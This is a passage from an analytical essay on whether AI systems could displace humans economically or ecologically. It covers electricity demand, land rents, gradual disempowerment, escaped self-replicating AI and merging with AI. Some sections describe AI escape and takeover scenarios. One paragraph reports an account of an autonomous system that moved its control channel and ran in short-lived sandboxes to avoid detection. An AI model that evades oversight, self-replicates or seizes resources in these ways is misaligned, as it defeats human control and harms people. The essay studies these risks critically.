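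A share of 3% could still become important, since the fast type in the first worked example also had a tiny share for a long time. If data centres kept growing at the projected 14% a year and all other demand grew by 3%, they would use half of the world's electricity in the early 2060s. The IEA makes no such forecast, and there are good reasons to doubt that the pace could last that long. Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are already slowing construction. In the terms of the made-up example, AI may hit these limits before it takes what people need, although homes and factories need grid connections too.

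Efficiency gains make AI's energy use even harder to forecast. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so a shift towards these uses can outweigh the savings.

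AI could also reduce energy use elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known applications, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is nearly four times the energy data centres are expected to use as electricity in 2030. So far, companies have been slow to adopt these applications.

The pressure is much greater in some places than the world average. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), cites the November outlook as saying that planned data centres in some fast-growing markets would need more power than the current peak demand there. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom.

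### Whether households pay more

More demand can raise or lower the price of electricity, because much of the cost is the fixed cost of power plants and lines. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year to run and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents for each one. A new data centre then uses another 250 million. If the grid has spare capacity, the same costs are spread over more electricity and the price can fall to 8 cents. If the grid needs new lines and plants that cost $50 million a year, the price rises to 12 cents. If the data centre pays that $50 million itself, everyone else can still pay 8 cents.

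The IEA likewise concludes, in general terms, that prices can fall where there is spare supply and rise where supply is tight. Data centres are a difficult case because they are large, clustered and quick to build, whereas power plants and lines take years. Their owners also tend to ask for bigger connections than they use at first, so a grid company may build too much or too little. The agency warns that this could raise prices in some places, but says regulators can decide who pays for the new equipment.

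This evidence supports a weaker version of premise 4, in which AI sometimes makes a resource more expensive for people nearby. It does not show that people in general are losing electricity to machines.

### Who is buying the electricity

AI systems use the electricity, but the people and firms that buy AI services create the demand for it. According to the IEA, the main AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Companies build data centres because they expect this growth to continue. Their own profits no longer cover the cost, so they also need outside investors, who would stop lending if they expected poor returns.

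AI systems' use of electricity is very different from *Paramecium*'s use of food in Gause's flask. *Paramecium* turns food directly into more *Paramecium*, whether or not anyone wants more. AI systems in 2026 do not take electricity in order to reproduce, and most of their growth would end if people stopped paying for AI services.

So the present competition is mainly between some human uses of electricity and others, but it can still be harsh. According to 金融界, about 85% of households in emerging economies outside China face serious heat, but fewer than 20% have air conditioning. The IEA expects cooling to account for more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand up to 2035. A family that wants its first air conditioner may have to bid for power against a company whose much richer customers live on another continent.

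### An economy without human demand

The economist Anton Korinek thinks machines would not need human customers forever. Economics normally treats humans as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest, but Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves and that supply services such as labour. People absorb food and housing, for example, while machines absorb electricity and spare parts.

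In the model, the number of entities of each type grows or shrinks according to what they absorb. Output depends on human labour, machine labour and something that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. Everything produced goes to one side or the other:

absorbed by humans + absorbed by machines = total output

Korinek then asks which combinations of human and machine numbers can last, and calls this set the absorption frontier. Its shape depends on how productive machines are. If a machine needs 1 unit of upkeep and adds only 0.8 units to output, each extra machine leaves 0.2 units less for people. If it adds 1.5 units, each extra machine leaves 0.5 units more for people, and the Earth can support more people with machines than without them. But land is fixed, so extra machines eventually add less and less. Beyond some number, even productive machines need more upkeep than they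 add to output, as they did in Ely and Szentes's economy.

One point on the frontier is an economy with no humans, which Korinek describes as "of the machines by the machines for the machines". Its firms could buy from one another, which answers the common objection that it would collapse for lack of customers. A mine could sell copper to a chip factory, which sells chips to a robot maker, which sells robots back to the mine. All the output would go into maintaining and expanding the machines.

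This shows that an economy without human demand is logically possible, but not that one is near or that the present economy is turning into one. The model works only if machines can do every essential job, including repairing one another. If one essential job still required people, the machines would depend on those people, who could charge a high price for their work.

Korinek also mentions trends that would fit the rise of machines as consumers, such as rising land prices in Silicon Valley and workers' falling share of income. Both have other plausible causes, including building restrictions and trade, so they are weak evidence for the model.

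Where people end up on the frontier depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain resources legally, by being more productive or investing more patiently, or illegally, by trickery or force. Korinek's example of illegal gain is a computer virus, which uses processors and power without permission. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, summarises his concern that intelligent machines, or people enhanced by technology, could take a growing share of scarce resources until ordinary people fall below subsistence.

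### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists would expect trade to prevent this. According to the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can write 100 programs or clean 10 rooms, while a worker can write one program or clean 5 rooms. The robot gives up 10 programs for each room it cleans, while the worker gives up only a fifth of a program. If the robot's owner gives the worker 5 programs for each room, she can clean 5 rooms in an hour and receive 25 programs, instead of the one she could have written. The owner gives up 5 programs per room instead of 10.

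The argument is sound as long as robot time is scarce. If firms can keep building robots, a worker's wage cannot stay above the cost of having a robot do the same work. For example, if a robot cleans 10 rooms an hour and costs $4 an hour to run, a person who cleans 5 rooms an hour can earn at most $2 an hour. Hiring people also has other costs, such as checking their work. If these exceed the value a worker adds, firms won't hire that worker.

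Even a trade that benefits both sides may not pay enough to live on. A worker might earn 100 a month and need the food from one plot of land, which used to rent for 60. Then a data centre company offers 120 for the plot, perhaps for solar panels. The worker is as productive as before, and both she and her employer still gain from her job. But whoever grows her food now has to match the company's offer, so the food costs at least 120, which is more than she earns.

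The result depends on how much land she owns. The table shows what she has left each month after paying for the land that feeds her, ignoring other costs:

| | Land rents for 60 | Land rents for 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns no land | 40 | −20 |
| Owns one plot | 100 | 100 |
| Owns two plots | 160 | 220 |

The worker without land can no longer feed herself, although her wage has not changed. The owner of one plot is safe, and gains if she can rent it out for 120 and buy food grown more cheaply elsewhere. The data centre has made the owner of two plots richer. Comparative advantage guarantees that all three can gain from working, but it doesn't determine whether wages will rise as fast as rents.

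Land prices are far from this today. The IEA expects data centres to use an average of about 108 gigawatts of electricity in 2030. Solar farms in sunny places produce roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so supplying all of that electricity from solar would take about 11,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Jamaica. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland and pasture, over 4,000 times as much. AI could also make food cheaper by improving crops and farm machinery. The example therefore describes what would happen if machine demand for land became enormous, and is not a guide to food prices in 2030.

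For that case, Korinek proposes paying everyone a regular subsistence income, steering technological progress, and establishing what he calls a human reservation, meaning property that people hold with restrictions, presumably on selling it.

The first two policies differ in how they respond to rising rents. An income of 20 a month would be enough to save the worker without land. If the rent rose to 200, she would need an income of 100, and the government would have to agree to the increase. A plot she could not sell would feed her at any rent, but she would forgo the profit from selling it, and it would protect her only as long as the state enforced her right to it. With either policy, her survival depends less on how productive she is than on what she owns and whether the government protects it.

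### Whether ownership would last

People own nearly all capital today, so they might be able to live off what AI systems produce, as landlords live off rent. The essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that this is unlikely to last in a competitive economy. It compares humans to the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. One or two centuries later, the aristocracy had lost most of its relative power, in some countries without violence.

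The essay gives three main reasons: the valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, many landowners were slow to follow, and it was hard to invest in everything. Much of the growth came from new firms, some of which needed little outside money, so an investor with shares in every large company would still miss the start-ups that replaced them.

Third, owners cannot charge for value they fail to foresee. A feudal lord knew roughly what a plot would yield, so if it yielded 100 and the tenant needed 60, the lord could ask for almost all of the other 40. But if a lender expects an AI venture to make 100 and it makes 1,000, whoever runs the venture keeps the difference. According to the essay, independent AI agents are likely to build up their own capital from such gains and reinvest it.

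Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 15% a year, while the 99% that people own grows by 5%. After about 50 years, the two groups are equally wealthy. People are then nearly 12 times as rich as at the start, so their loss is only relative. But total wealth has grown about 23-fold, and if the price of land rises in step with it, people's wealth buys only half as much land as before. That is an absolute loss, and it would extend to anything else in fixed supply whose price rose the same way.

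One reader of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another replied that most noble families are no longer nobles or landlords. A more serious objection from readers is that existing law does not let AI systems own anything. Unless that changes, the unforeseen gains go to the people who run AI firms, which would make some people much richer than others without moving wealth from humans to machines.

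Another reader thought that people would keep most of their capital if AI systems reliably served their owners. Aristocrats who owned half of all capital would have done much better if half of all industrialists had been devoted to enriching them. People with such AI advisers would not be slow to find new investments, and AI systems run for other purposes would have no advantage over them. This answers the essay well for people who already have capital, but the worker without land would still need someone to give her a share.

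### Gradual disempowerment

That makes her depend on politics. In a democracy, people without property can vote for taxes on those who have it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that votes may also lose their force, even if no AI system ever makes a sudden bid for power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they expect this to happen in three areas:

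- In the economy, AI systems replace human workers and then the people who make the decisions.
- In culture, AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and can exploit their weaknesses.
- In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI leaves people few ways to take part.

The political part of the argument depends on what governments need from their citizens. If taxes on wages bring in 80% of a government's revenue and half of the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 40% of its income. If AI companies provide nearly all the revenue and taxes on wages only 5%, the government loses 2.5% from the same strike. Soldiers and officials can also refuse unjust orders, but not if machines have taken over their jobs. People may therefore still have the right to vote but be unable to make a government respect the result.

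Losses in one area can worsen losses in another. Workers without wages have less money to fund political campaigns, and a government that ignores them has less reason to protect their savings. Someone who loses their savings but can still work has a way to recover, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has none if that income stops.

The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states may care less about citizens whose labour has no value, and that power could then end up with a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. But it sees little reason for those people to lose power too, since they can tell AI systems that follow instructions to stop. The exception is if the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.

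The head of a company or a state might end up approving decisions that AI systems have prepared and that no human has time to check. The British king is in a similar position, since His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in his name but he has no say in how the government spends them. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings lost their power partly through conflict, not just because administration became too complicated. Parliament fought a civil war against one and drove out another. Rulers who noticed that they were losing control to machines might also fight, and obedient AI systems would give them good means of doing so.

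The disagreement may not matter much for the worker without land, because a few people with all the power could let her starve as easily as machines could. But it matters a great deal for premise 4, which is about humans losing resources to AI systems. If the critics are right, most humans are more likely to lose resources to a few other humans who use AI than to the AI systems themselves.

Jedlička himself criticises such scenarios for leaving out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and show societies sliding into disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe is coming. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and fear of losing their jobs or votes could likewise lead people to organise long before AI systems could replace them. He expects conflict over AI, with some countries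 adopting it much faster than others and some trends reversing.

Early evidence supports part of this. The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centres, partly over electricity prices. These protests are happening while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Jedlička does not show that resistance will succeed, and conflict could leave people worse off. But anyone who argues that people will lose their influence gradually has to explain why they would not use it while they have it.

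### Moving to space

In Bardi's account, AI systems run mainly on solar power and compete for land with people, who use it mostly to grow food. In his extreme case, machines cover the whole Earth with panels and nothing living survives. He warns that people could be "paneled out" even in milder cases. But he thinks the competition may end because the machines leave.

Bardi then looks for land where humans could survive because machines do badly there, as grass survives above the treeline on a mountain because trees cannot grow. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people have traditionally lived, and badly in wet forests and at high latitudes. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. Panels still produce some power under clouds, though, so machines might expand into that land once the deserts were full.

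Bardi expects machines to concentrate on building a ring of satellites and to leave most of the Earth alone, largely because solar panels receive more energy in space. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel in space constantly receives 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with the average of about 200 watts he gives for the best places on the ground. After allowing for other differences, he estimates that panels in space have a ten- to fifteen-fold advantage.

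Solar power can cost more in orbit than on the ground, even though panels in orbit get more sunlight. If a panel in orbit produces 10 times as much power but costs 20 times as much to build and launch, the same money buys twice as much power on the ground. Computers in orbit also have to shed their heat without air or water and withstand radiation. Bardi thinks engineers can solve both problems, but the solutions add to the cost.

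Cheaper power in space would not necessarily make machines give up the Earth either. They could use both, as long as a panel on the ground produced more than it cost. Bardi assumes that machines will be short of materials and will put what they have where it earns most. This assumption is reasonable at first, but mining the Moon and asteroids would remove the shortage. Ellen's reply about invasive species also applies, since the machines that stayed on the Earth would go on multiplying. And if the machines in space built enough collectors around the Sun, they would block the light that crops need, even if no machines took over farmland.

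Bardi's peaceful outcome is also a poor one for people. He expects the machines to take most of the unmined minerals. People would then recycle the remains of the old civilisation, and might have to return to farming, with less technology and a smaller population. In his scenario, people get the temperate and polar regions, while the machines keep some land near the equator, where hundreds of millions of people live now. He calls this coexistence, and it is in Gause's sense, because both populations survive. It is also absolute displacement, because people hold much less than before.

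The transition is more dangerous than the final state because the first rockets, chips and orbital panels have to come from factories on Earth, so demand for land, power and metals here would rise before it fell. If rents stayed at 120 for ten years and then dropped back to 60, the worker without land would need 20 a month from somebody for all ten years.

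## Whether the fitter population must displace the other

Even if AI systems and people need the same land and power, the population that grows faster doesn't have to end up with all of it. Boudry thinks some AI systems could well escape human control, copy themselves and evolve, but he doubts that this would end in human extinction or defeat. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and that the contest between malware and the defences against it has gone on for decades without either side winning for good. Escaped systems would also face AI systems that people still control, and those would probably have far more hardware.

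### Parasites and their hosts

A disease often dies out before its host does because it spreads less easily as hosts become rare. Suppose each sick animal infects three others in a population of 900, and this rate falls in proportion to the population. At 300 animals, each sick animal infects only one other, and below that the disease dies out.

*Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* describes how this protection can fail. A second species, or another life stage of the same one, may carry the infection without dying of it. Tadpoles, for example, often survive infection with a fungus that kills adult amphibians, and the fungus also spreads through water. These carriers keep spreading the infection however rare the vulnerable animals become.

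Tasmanian devils face another danger, a contagious cancer that spreads when they bite each other, often during mating. If devils keep finding mates even when few are left, there is no population size below which the disease must die out. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* therefore warns that the cancer might wipe them out, though it reports that no pathogen confined to one host species is known to have wiped out its host.

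An escaped AI system would run on computers rather than inside people, and would depend on people only because they operate the power stations, mines and chip factories. As long as it depends on them, killing them would also destroy the system, and Boudry's comparison holds. A reader of Boudry's essay adds that pathogens tied to one host tend to become milder, and are usually most harmful just after jumping to a new species.

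Once machines could do all of this work, they would be the equivalent of a reservoir. The number of AI systems would no longer fall as the number of people did, so nothing would protect the last few people. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection for helpfulness similarly disappears once AI systems can do a modest part of their own repairs.

### Hunters and large animals

Predators that can switch to other food have driven many species extinct. *Open border ecosystems* cites a count in which invasive predators are implicated in the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of recent extinctions in those groups. According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to wipe out native species. This difference favours Boudry, since the replicator argument is mainly about competition.

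The worst precedent for him is the disappearance of many of the world's large mammals between about 50,000 and 5,000 years ago. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* attributes the losses to human hunting, because in regions where no earlier human species had lived, every well-dated extinction came around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had long lived alongside evolving humans. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* notes that researchers still debate how much climate contributed.

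Even the large animal species that survived lost most of their numbers. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the past population sizes of 139 living species from their genomes and estimates that the total abundance of large animals fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years.

The hunters might not have noticed the decline. Suppose a mammoth population would grow by 3% a year without hunting, and hunters kill 3.2% a year. The population shrinks by only about 5% in 25 years, but after 3,500 years it is a thousandth of its original size. Hunters with other food would not starve as mammoths became rare, so nothing forced them to stop.

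Boudry concedes the precedent in a footnote, but answers that it was a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and large, dumb animals, whereas escaped AI systems would have to compete with benign ones. Mammoths did lack allies as clever as the hunters. But his answer works only if the benign systems are about as capable as the escaped ones and stay benign. If an escaped system is a copy of the model that guards against it, that model may share the flaw that led to the escape. People would also depend on the benign systems for their safety, because they could not win such a contest themselves.

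### Malware and its defenders

Computer worms and viruses have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to infect. Boudry calls this a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". Some malware changes its own code to avoid recognition, but defenders have always caught up before it infected every computer.

However, the experiment did not test anything like an evolving AI system. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* points out that the viruses of the 1980s did not evolve. Later viruses could disguise themselves, but mostly by methods their programmers had given them, and people devised new kinds of attack. The arms race was therefore between human attackers and human defenders, who were about equally intelligent.

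A capable AI system could study the repair that had stopped it and write a new attack. A reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes the Hugging Face break-in in similar terms. By this account, the system operated over a weekend with no person directing it, moving its control channel between public services and running in many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. Defenders can use AI too, and they can repair their software before anyone attacks it. The old stalemate between attackers and defenders is therefore a poor guide once general intelligence is involved, but it remains unclear which side would win.

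The difficulty of obtaining hardware is a better reason for optimism. Another reader points out that every processor has an owner who wants to use it, and that a self-improving system would have to steal so much computing power that the theft would be noticed. A worm can run unnoticed on a home computer, but a leading AI model needs many specialised chips. However, a system with money could rent them, and a data centre's owner has much less reason to question a customer who pays on time than to expel an intruder.

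### Resistance and the speed of the race

Müller and colleagues' warning about imperfect control applies here because, as with antibiotics, each incomplete clean-up leaves the copies that are hardest to remove. Boudry observes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. Smallpox had no animal reservoir, but an escaped AI system could leave copies on disconnected drives that someone might restart years later.

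Antibiotics can also help resistant bacteria by killing the ordinary ones that compete with them. Similarly, clearing AI systems off stolen computers could free those computers for the most evasive systems to occupy. Owners could prevent this by repairing the machines and putting them back to use at once.

Resistance would make escaped systems hard to remove, but that doesn't mean they would dominate. Resistant bacteria kill many people each year without displacing humanity. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further, arguing that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert what people need to survive. It adds that this would not require superior intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any. But rabies has not exterminated mammals, and people have survived competition with bacteria for food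 throughout history. Whether AI replicators would eventually divert what people need depends on how well people keep them in check.

Boudry thinks extinction would require a "fast takeoff", in which a system with a slight edge improves itself so quickly that nobody can respond. How fast is fast enough depends on how soon defenders can catch up. Suppose escaped systems hold 0.1% of the world's computing power and find a new method of attack. Until defenders learn to stop it, the ratio of escaped to controlled computing power grows exponentially:

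| Growth advantage per day | Escaped share if defenders need 10 days | Escaped share if defenders need 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 0.7 (the ratio doubles daily) | 52% | Over 99.99% |

In the top row, the arms race could continue for years, with each side gaining a little in turn, while in the bottom row a single delay could end it. Boudry finds the fast case implausible because other kinds of evolution don't work that way. But parasites and predators improve over generations and can't redesign themselves in an afternoon, so their history provides little evidence about the fast case.

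Physical limits offer more protection. Escaped systems might seize existing computers in days, but once they ran out of machines they could break into, they would need new chips and power stations to keep growing, and those take years to build. People could respond during those years, unless the systems had already disabled the networks needed for a response.

Because of this uncertainty, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle often ignores the benefits people give up, and he blames it for delaying nuclear power and COVID vaccines. But he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the practical disagreement is smaller than his objection suggests.

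### How both populations could persist

Ecologists often test for coexistence by asking whether each population can recover when it is rare and the other is common. A population can recover because its needs differ from the other's, as in Gause's second experiment, or because being rare gives it a large enough advantage.

Suppose AI systems' holdings of some resource grow 10 percentage points a year faster than people's when AI systems hold almost none of it. If this lead in growth shrinks by 1.2 points for every tenth of the resource they gain, it reaches zero when they hold 83%, and people keep the other 17%. If it shrinks by only 0.8 points per tenth, AI systems' holdings still grow 2 points a year faster when they hold nearly everything, and people's share falls towards zero.

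Rare AI systems could plausibly have an advantage over common ones, because defenders would concentrate on the most common strains. In Tierra, according to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, parasites led to parasites of parasites, then to forms of immunity and cooperation. A world of escaped AI systems might likewise have no single winner. That would not help humans, who could still lose their land to many kinds of machine.

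People might have an advantage if some work still required them, since their wages would rise as they became scarcer. That advantage would disappear once machines could do everything. Some people might still pay extra for human company or human art, but they would need a source of income to do so.

A refuge would be more dependable. Some Australian mammals survive only on islands without foxes or cats. Even *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* mentions this, although it questions whether these predators caused the mainland losses. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, a 2026 rebuttal, strongly implicates them in most of those losses. Barriers also matter in digital worlds. In models and experiments on early replicators, parasites cause extinction unless compartments or spatial patterns stop them, as Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) explain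 in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*.

Defenders could use disconnected computer networks as a refuge and restart from them after an attack. People themselves would need a refuge that included farmland, water and power. A legal refuge, such as Korinek's human reservation, would last only while someone could enforce it against machines.

### Merging as a third outcome

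Humans and AI systems might also stop being separate competitors. Biologists call it a major transition in individuality when things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Ancient microbes merged into complex cells this way, and single cells became animals.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment on how such a unit might begin. Two strains of bacteria differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and the green strain grew faster. Researchers put equal mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60 wells.

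When the researchers chose wells at random, the fitter green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, which looked yellow, both strains persisted because wells that turned green left no successors. This required harsh intervention, however, since they discarded half of the communities every two days.

Rainey thinks a simple law could link humans and AI in a similar way. It might require everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy what their devices had learned onto their children's devices. Pairs of person and device would then differ, reproduce and pass on their differences, so selection could act on the pair. He expects each partner to become more dependent on the other, until they would stay paired without the law. He also worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what children inherit.

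His later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), sets out what people and AI would have to inherit together. A stable rule must give children a version of their parents' AI, so that differences between human-AI pairs carry over to the next generation. The AI need not enter human DNA, and the child need not receive the same device. Under this test, one central AI system that everyone consults would not create a new individual, however much it influenced people's lives. AI systems that copied themselves could form a new individual with humans if the two became reliably coupled, as partners in a symbiosis do.

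Current AI assistants fit the rule badly. If a company gives every user the same new model each month, it largely erases whatever differences the assistants had inherited. Human generations are also long. If one kind of pair left 5% more descendants than the rest each generation, it would need about 94 generations, well over 2,000 years, to grow from 1% of the population to half.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* also describes a faster possibility. Companies compete but rarely produce offspring that resemble them. If a company stored its routines, training methods and decisions in portable AI systems, someone could copy the systems to a new site and recruit people to work with them. Markets would then favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and a combination could reproduce in months.

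### What would remain of human interests

In earlier transitions, the parts lost independence. Complex cells arose from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. In his company example, the company would likely hire and keep people who comply with AI-run routines.

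*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) is more hopeful and recommends continued merging as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. Estep argues that the people who control AI systems already protect them, improve them and acquire chips and energy for them, and that control may gradually pass to the systems as a result. Merging could well reduce the risk of extinction, because a merged unit that needs its human part has to keep it alive. It is a weaker hedge against irrelevance, because a part can be indispensable without being in control, as mitochondria are in most complex cells.

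Survival inside such a unit would not guarantee a good life either. People keep billions of chickens alive, many of them in misery. An anxious, lonely human partner could be as useful as a happy one, in which case selection on the pair would not favor happiness.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human and an AI system could become one unit of evolution without becoming one mind. The human could still have separate wishes, and mind when the unit kept overriding them. Rainey and Michael Hochberg, who wrote about such mergers in 2025, expect the outcome to depend less on the technology than on societies, governments and institutions, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

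### What extinction would require besides higher fitness

To infer that fitter AI systems would drive humans extinct, the argument needs four further conditions:

1. Overlapping needs. AI systems must take things that people cannot live without, or harm people directly. They must also be able to manage without human work, or they would decline along with their hosts.
2. A lasting advantage. The lead must survive countermeasures, including those of AI systems under human control, and must not vanish as people become rare.
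3. No refuge. People must have no place with enough food, water and power that AI systems cannot reach, do not want or have to leave alone.
4. Too little time. AI systems must gain ground faster than people can notice, agree on a response and carry it out. A slow decline can also meet this condition if nobody recognises it until people have lost the means to act.

Subjecting a population takes less than displacing it. A company run by AI could depend on its workers and leave them somewhere to live, without competing with them for anything, yet still make every important decision for them. It would only need to become too hard for them to leave before they organised against it.

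## Whether values other than growth can survive competition

People could avoid all of these dangers for a century and still lose later. Premise 5 is that nothing stops the process in time, and over millions of years even agents with a tiny advantage have time to take over. By then the competition may be among many kinds of agents that want different things, such as happy lives, knowledge or simply more growth, rather than between humans and AI systems.

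### Minds without consciousness or leisure

Bostrom's 2004 paper argues against the belief that evolution tends to lead somewhere good. The long record of progress from bacteria to humans is weak evidence about what comes next. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it started, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others and see the same record.

Bostrom's first scenario starts with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that scans a brain and runs it as a program. Uploads can copy themselves, and to save effort they begin to buy skills from others. They get arithmetic from one company, language from another, and eventually pay someone else to make their personal decisions. An upload that still does these things itself may enjoy the work, but it earns less and so makes fewer copies. In the end the economy may consist of specialised modules,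 none of them conscious. Bostrom fears this outcome because nobody in such a rich and clever society could enjoy anything, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy music, games and friendship partly because these tastes helped their ancestors, but the same tastes may be a burden in a future economy. Suppose the population of uploads that never play grows by 20% a month, while the population of uploads that spend 5% of their income on play grows by 19%. If the uploads that never play start as 1 in 1,000, they make up half the total after about 69 years.

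Fast copying would also use up the wealth that pays for leisure. Average income has risen in modern times because the economy has grown faster than the population. If the number of uploads doubled every week, it would grow a billionfold in 30 weeks, and no economy could grow that fast. Incomes would fall until most uploads could barely pay for the computers they ran on. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would go bankrupt unless it also limited copying.

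Consciousness might survive if it is useful. The most productive minds may resemble human ones, for instance if a module for arithmetic works well only when engineers fit it closely to the modules for language and decisions. Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on this, because the human design may be best only for brains that cannot copy or exchange their parts.

Play and art might survive as displays of fitness. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit, because an unfit one could not maintain it, and a joke or a poem can likewise show off a good mind. But uploads that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly instead of relying on displays. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, where competing chiefs had vast amounts of wealth destroyed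 in public.

Even if agents that enjoy life kept everything they owned, Bostrom would call it a disaster for agents that only grow to take the rest of the universe, because those resources could have supported many good lives. Someone who cares only about what existing people stand to lose would find that outcome acceptable.

### Colonists who cannot afford to stop

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied the same reasoning to space. He imagined colonists who build up a colony around one star and then launch "seeds" towards stars further out. Nobody can enforce property rights over stars not yet reached, so colonists who linger fall behind, and only those with the highest sustainable average speed remain at the frontier.

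As an example, suppose the stars are 10 light-years apart and three groups set out together:

| Colonists | Years spent at each star | Speed of ships, as a share of light speed | Distance reached after 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlers | 500 | 50% | about 190 light-years |
| Racers | 20 | 50% | 2,500 light-years |
| Reckless racers | 1 | 10% | about 990 light-years |

The reckless racers lose to the ordinary ones because one year is too short to build good ships. The settlers have the best lives, but at every star they reach after the first few, racers have already taken whatever they could use in 20 years.

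Forecasts about distant civilisations are usually hopeless because nobody knows their technology or tastes. Hanson thinks the frontier of space colonisation is an exception. If nothing travels faster than light, he argues, selection may eventually determine how colonists there behave, whatever the first ones wanted.

That holds only if the colonists do not coordinate. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but there is little coordination on larger scales, so biologists can predict a lot from selection alone. If colonists agreed on who owned which stars, they could take their time settling them. They would probably have to agree before leaving, because a later agreement could not easily reach ships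 already on their way.

### Human labour and human values

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that human workers will almost certainly be unable to compete with advanced AI in the long run, but he does not think this means human values will lose too. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents set its goal because they value their children. AI systems could likewise do all the earning and fighting for goals that people choose.

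This requires AI systems that reliably do what people want. Making them reliable may take extra resources or reduce their performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith sets that tax aside and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if everyone could direct AI systems perfectly.

One possible disadvantage is a race that everyone would rather avoid. Suppose two groups of colonists would each get 50 stars' worth of resources if both took their time, and 30 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 70 and the other 10. Each group does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would get more if neither raced than if both did. Arms races often have the same structure.

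An agreement can solve this kind of problem, and it doesn't always take a government. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who risked overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries also cut their use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, although no world government forced them to.

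Future technology might make agreements easier to trust. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. They might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce the terms on both sides. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads correctly but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could take credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

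Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is less sure. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than people would from each other's brain scans. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will help honesty more than deception.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

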